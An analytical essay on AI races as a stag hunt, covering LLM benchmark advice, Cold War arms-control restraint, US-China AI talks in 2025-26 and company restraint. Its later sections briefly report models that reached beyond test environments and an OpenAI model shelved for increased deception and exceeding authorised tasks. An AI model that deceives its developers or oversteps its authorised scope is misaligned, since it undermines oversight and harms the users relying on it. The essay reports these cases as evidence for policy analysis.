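More capable models did not consistently do better across the six kinds of game. Pairing different models lowered the rate of mutual restraint in stag hunts by about 7 points on average.

Removing the story and showing only the payoffs raised mutual restraint from 70 to 90 percent for Claude 4.5 Opus but lowered it from 84 to 22 percent for Llama 3.3 70B. How a model plays in a story is therefore a poor guide to what it would advise if an official gave it a table of numbers, and vice versa.

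Cobben and colleagues count mutual restraint as the right answer, but a model that recommends racing is not necessarily making a mistake. How confident a player must be that the other will show restraint before doing the same depends on the payoffs in each scenario, and in some stag hunts racing is the sensible choice for a player with no idea what the other will do. A useful next test would vary this required confidence, as Dal Bó and colleagues did with people, and check whether the models' advice changes with it.

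The benchmark also included prompts that reported a promise, a binding contract or a mediator's advice. Across all six kinds of game, the mediator's advice helped most, raising the share of socially best outcomes by 31 percentage points. In chicken, where the best reply to a rival who gives way is to press on, crashes rose from 6 percent to 26 percent after a promise and to 38 percent after a contract. Reassurance can thus make a model more aggressive when the game rewards exploiting a cautious rival, a danger that also exists in a prisoner's dilemma.

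These prompts do not test Aumann's objection. In the stag-hunt template, a player who plans to race does better if the other races too (P > T), and so has no reason to promise restraint falsely. All 15 models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may give different advice.

### From the laboratory to governments

Restraining while a rival raced cost a student in the main version of Dal Bó and colleagues' experiment at most $17.50, and it cost an online participant in the AI race a pound or two. A government might believe that it would lose its independence by making the same mistake. Officials also have months to deliberate, intelligence about the rival and colleagues who disagree with them. It isn't obvious whether these differences make racing more or less likely. Deliberation could reduce the random behaviour that Fernández Domingos and Han found, but in log-linear learning more careful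 choices make mutual racing more common.

Two great powers also deal with each other repeatedly, so they resemble van Huyck and colleagues' fixed pairs, who did well, more than the changing partners in most stag hunt experiments. But those pairs could fail in early rounds and try again. If an AI race allows only one attempt, first-round behaviour is the better guide. In the game from Dal Bó and colleagues that requires the same confidence as the running example, 44 percent of people chose restraint in the first round. If two such people chose independently, both would choose restraint about 20 percent of the time, and one would choose restraint while the other raced about half the time.

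Comparisons within an experiment are more likely to carry over to governments than the percentages, which changed greatly just because people had other games on the screen. Restraint becomes more common as the required confidence falls, and this holds across many payoffs and several groups of players. Evidence on how leaders respond is thinner. Yarhi-Milo and colleagues' survey of Israeli legislators shows that researchers can study real decision-makers, but the legislators did not have to choose between restraint and racing when a rival's choice would affect their payoff.

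## What has followed when governments and companies showed restraint?

Governments have sometimes given up weapons before a rival agreed to do the same. What the rival could have learned from such an act depends on how much the government sacrificed, whether a greedy state would have made the same sacrifice, and whether the rival could see it. The rival's next move is also evidence, but it needs careful interpretation because a rival may match an act of restraint for its own reasons.

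### Four cases from arms control

In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons. It destroyed its stocks over the next few years, and in 1972 it joined the Soviet Union and many other states in signing a treaty that banned such weapons. Soviet leaders then secretly approved a programme much larger than the American one. Tens of thousands of people eventually worked in it, many of them for Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organisation. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on bad meat, and Russia admitted to the programme only in 1992.

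The American sacrifice was smaller than it looked. *A Farewell to Germs* (Tucker 2002) describes an administration that saw little military use for biological weapons and did not want other countries to copy them. Nixon told his speechwriter William Safire that the United States would answer a germ attack with nuclear weapons. In the running example's terms, the nuclear arsenal had raised S, the payoff from restraining alone, to at least P, the payoff when both sides arm. A state in that position can give up biological weapons without trusting its rival. A greedy state with nuclear weapons might also give them up, to keep a cheap weapon away from weaker countries.

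Soviet officials also had trouble verifying that the restraint was real, since the treaty provided for no inspections. Ken Alibek, once Biopreparat's deputy head, wrote in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed in a secret American programme until he visited American sites in 1991. Raymond Garthoff (2000), a historian and former diplomat, argues in *Polyakov's Run* that American intelligence had encouraged this belief by feeding Moscow false reports through a double agent. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas (2012), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, also stress the role of Soviet scientists, notably the biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, who persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering had military uses. Better evidence of American disarmament might have slowed the programme if fear drove it, but if the attraction was a secret lead, that evidence would have made the lead look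 larger.

In 1985, Mikhail Gorbachev announced that the Soviet Union would stop testing nuclear weapons from 6 August, the fortieth anniversary of the bombing of Hiroshima, and would not resume if the United States stopped too. The Reagan administration refused. Gorbachev extended the pause several times, and the Soviet Union went more than 18 months without a test while the United States carried out more than 20. The Soviet Union resumed testing in February 1987.

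American officials argued that the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and could easily pause. That was a fair objection to the first five months, since a greedy state might have paused that long for the propaganda alone, but it is less convincing for the full 18 months. Seismometers pick up all but small underground explosions, and in 1986 Soviet authorities let a private group of American scientists set up instruments near their main test site, so detection was not the main obstacle. But the Reagan administration said that the United States needed to test for as long as it relied on nuclear weapons. A government that prefers to test even when its rival has stopped is not in a stag hunt, and reassurance will not change its choice.

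The Soviet moratorium had some effect inside the United States. In August 1986 the House of Representatives voted to cut off money for all but the smallest nuclear tests, though the measure did not become law. In *Unarmed Forces*, Matthew Evangelista (1999) gives much of the credit for the Soviet policy to scientists who worked across the two blocs. When Gorbachev announced another pause in October 1991, Congress imposed an American one within a year. By then the Soviet Union had collapsed, so the American pause is poor evidence that the first Soviet one had a delayed effect.

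The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles was an exchange, so neither side had to restrain itself alone. It banned all American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. A greedy Soviet government could still have liked this uneven exchange, because it removed American Pershing II missiles from West Germany, where they could strike Soviet territory within minutes.

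Two other concessions are better evidence of a change in Soviet intentions. Gorbachev stopped insisting that Reagan first accept limits on missile defence, and he agreed to inspections on Soviet soil, which earlier Soviet leaders had resisted for decades. Kydd applies his model of reassurance to this period and treats the treaty as one of several costly signals that persuaded the West. Even so, George H. W. Bush's administration spent months after taking office in 1989 reviewing whether to trust Gorbachev.

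Historians disagree about why the Soviet Union made these concessions. Some credit NATO's deployment of its own missiles from 1983, which gave Moscow something to bargain for. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth, in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000), emphasize economic decline, which made competing with the West too expensive. Robert English replies in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* (2002) that decline left several courses open, and that Gorbachev and his advisers chose theirs because their ideas had changed. The disagreement matters for equilibrium selection because economic decline would have changed one player's payoffs by making racing less attractive, while new ideas would have changed the player itself. On English's account, the West had to work out whether that change was genuine.

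The reciprocal cuts of 1991 look most like an escape from the worse equilibrium of a stag hunt. On 27 September, Bush announced that the United States would destroy its ground-launched short-range nuclear weapons and remove short-range ones from its surface ships and attack submarines. He asked the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev announced similar cuts eight days later, and Boris Yeltsin added to them in January 1992. The two sides signed no treaty and agreed on no inspections. *The Presidential Nuclear Initiatives of 1991–1992* (Koch 2012) describes how the Bush administration deliberately avoided a long negotiation.

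Speed mattered because a failed coup in August had raised doubts about who would control the Soviet arsenal. Bush needed Soviet leaders to gather up their warheads, and an American cut made that easier for them to justify. The United States also gave up little. The Warsaw Pact had dissolved, and many of the short-range weapons in Germany could have reached only countries that were no longer enemies. A greedy state could also have given them up, so the offer was a weak signal of American preferences. It worked better as a cue for when and how to cut, given to a rival that already wanted to.

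It is hard to know how much of the Soviet response Bush's offer caused, because the Soviet army had already begun to withdraw short-range nuclear warheads from Eastern Europe and some of the outlying republics. Nobody verified the cuts. Russia still has a large stock of these weapons, and the United States has accused it of not keeping all of its 1991 and 1992 promises. The missile treaty, which did have inspections, lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile.

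### What the United States and China have offered and refused

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. Later that year, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Donald Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI risks after returning to office in 2025. Sheng (2025), in *A 'New Yalta' for AI Governance?*, describes this as a shift from braking to accelerating, and adds that China had consistently put development before governance.

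In February 2025 China signed the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris, and the United States declined to. In July the White House published a plan called *Winning the Race*, and within days China's premier proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. In September an American official told the United Nations Security Council that his government rejected centralised international control of AI. China's proposal was more cooperative in tone, but it is weak evidence of restraint because it would have given China a larger part in writing the rules without committing it to slow down.

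The two governments began talking again in 2026. Trump visited Beijing in May, and Xi visited Washington in September. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of China, 2026) lists two results on AI from Xi's visit, a regular dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures but called AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was not clear which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report.

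Such a channel could stop a government from mistaking an accident for an attack. It is not evidence that either government would hold back development, since a state that intended to race would also want to avoid an accidental war. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Trump said at the September summit that he was reluctant to add safeguards because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

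On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release. Six days later, the Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, which Chinese companies had been renting in data centres abroad. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). American officials could see the rule as a way to make a race safer by keeping a lead, but Chinese officials had at least as much reason to see it as racing.

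Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, and that no major operation should start without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese account of the meeting, reports that Xi said AI should always remain under human control, but it does not mention military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that the agreement appears in no written statement from the talks. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

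A greedy state could easily promise to involve humans in military AI decisions. Few governments want a machine to start a war on its own, and Bessent said the agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Violations would also be easy to hide. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, replies to Sisson in *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* that an observer can hardly tell a drone or satellite that uses AI from one that does not. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese contributor to the same collection, warns that the human in such a system may do little more than formally approve the machine's recommendations. Outsiders would therefore need evidence that the person had a real chance to refuse.

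The closest the United States came to a concession was allowing China to buy Nvidia's H200 chips under licence. A state that wanted to maximise its lead would not sell its rival computing power, so the sales might have reassured Beijing. But they also earned money for an American company, and the H200 was not Nvidia's best chip. Bessent reported few Chinese orders and said China was trying to build its own supply. Both are what one would expect if Beijing feared that the United States could cut off sales again.

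Xi and Trump also describe the race differently. In September, Xi called economic competition a race without winners or losers in which each side tries to catch up with the other, according to Financial Express' *US-China talks*. A few days later Trump said of AI, "You're going to have a winner and a loser," in remarks quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Taken literally, Trump's description leaves out mutual restraint, much as the British memorandum of 1903 on the Seistan railway did. Neither man gave anything up by making these remarks, and Xi's wording suits a country that is behind and would benefit if the country ahead slowed down.

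None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI, so the record does not yet include a test of how China would respond if the United States slowed down, or the reverse. The governments scheduled the next round of their dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan. The talks could still be useful later. In 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union could each act within days partly because their officials had spent years learning how the other side worked.

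### The White House accord

Trump made his remark about winners and losers on 29 September 2026, the day he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls on their most advanced models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor and a committee of independent board members. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the accord creates no legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

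The accord calls for companies to check their models but doesn't limit what those models can do. Like published test results, an audit could separate careful companies from careless ones, but that depends on who does it. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, the document names no common auditor or testing method, so a careless company could look for a lenient auditor. In December the White House gave firmer details, saying the six companies would have their safety teams and outside auditors in place by the end of the year and minimum standards for internal controls would follow by 31 January 2027, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

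The companies had other reasons to sign. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had recently disclosed cases in which their models reached beyond test environments, and voluntary audits might reassure customers or forestall stricter laws. But Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's chief executive and several others attended without signing. There is no sign that China or any Chinese company changed its behaviour in response. The accord gave them little to respond to, since it would let all six signatories continue at full speed.

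### Three acts of restraint by companies

Before releasing its Kimi K3.1 Pro model in October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had on that test.

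A company determined to win might have accepted that loss, because hacking is a small part of what most customers want. Moonshot also planned to publish the model's weights, and once it did, it could not withdraw the model or block dangerous requests. Removing the material reduced the risk that foreign governments would ban the model or blame the company for an attack. Publishing the weights made the result unusually visible, because anyone can test the finished model. But outsiders can't test the more dangerous version that Moonshot chose not to release, so they have to rely on Moonshot's account of how much it gave up.

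No American company or official is known to have held anything back in return. Four weeks after the release, Bessent was still citing "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks as a reason for American laboratories to keep their lead. He may not have meant Moonshot's, and a model that scores 81 percent can still do harm. An American official could take the same scores as evidence that a rival had more than doubled its hacking ability in one generation.

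In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release the following month. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to the Reuters article *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, the Wall Street Journal also described more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks.

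OpenAI lost sales and perhaps some ground to competitors by withholding the model, but a company interested only in profit might have done the same. Customers have little use for an agent that deceives them and exceeds its instructions, and OpenAI could have faced lawsuits over any damage. The delay was also short, as OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that stricter requirements are slowing its releases, but one cancelled launch is not enough evidence for that. Rivals would also want to know whether development slowed, which they cannot tell from a cancelled launch. No competitor is known to have delayed a model because OpenAI did.

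The third case drew a response, though so far only in words and data. On 30 November, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far their systems may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web, in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026), reports that they suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text it has not seen.

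Anthropic replied within four days. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, published the company's figures on that measure and offered to work with OpenAI. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and that companies could easily game it. He added that a limit on it would push them towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The 1987 missile treaty had a similar weakness, because it covered ground-launched missiles but not those launched from ships or aircraft.

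Anthropic's reply was more than a polite statement because it published figures that the company could have kept from competitors. But neither company has slowed down because of the exchange, and both had other motives for taking part. A limit can protect leading companies from those catching up. It also affects companies differently depending on how they make progress, so each has a reason to prefer a measure that would restrict its competitors first. Both companies were also under pressure. In *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, Kluth had described public alarm that September, during which Anthropic's chief executive was already urging rivals to slow down together.

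OpenAI's and Anthropic's proposals partly answer Aumann's objection because they include checks on compliance. A company that planned to race alone would want its rivals to accept limits, but it would have less reason to ask for a check that could expose its own breach. The exchange of proposals would become informative if both companies let outsiders measure their unreleased models, and more so if one of them reached a limit and stopped.

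### Can a company's restraint reassure a foreign government?

How much a rival can learn about a state from a company's restraint depends on how closely the company's conduct tracks the state's. A government that wants to race may still host cautious companies, since they have customers, courts and staff to worry about. Suppose that a leading company would shelve a dangerous model 60 percent of the time in a trustworthy state and 50 percent of the time in a greedy one. A rival that thought the state 60 percent likely to be trustworthy would raise its estimate to about 64 percent after seeing a model shelved, still below the two-thirds that restraint requires in the running example. If the company were equally likely to shelve the model in either kind of state, the rival's estimate would not change.

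There is good reason to think the link is weak in the American case. OpenAI shelved a model and proposed limits in the same autumn that Trump declared his opposition to "any form of globalist regulation". His officials describe the companies' lead as a national defence. A Chinese official who believed OpenAI's caution was sincere could still expect Washington to press other companies to continue, or to use a withheld model itself. Moonshot's choice is not clearly more informative, even though China's government has more control over its companies, because Washington cannot tell whether Moonshot acted on instructions, in anticipation of them or for commercial reasons.

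A company's restraint can reveal more about the technology. When a developer gives up revenue because its own model deceived testers, it gives both governments evidence of danger that a competitor's warning would not. In the RAND model, with a head start worth 2, raising the shared cost of racing from 3 to 4 lowers how confident a government must be that its rival will hold back from two-thirds to one half. A government that was 60 percent confident would then hold back, without trusting its rival any more than before.

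Each government has to draw that conclusion and expect the other to draw it. A rival could also read a shelved model as a sign that the leader is struggling and that now is the time to catch up.
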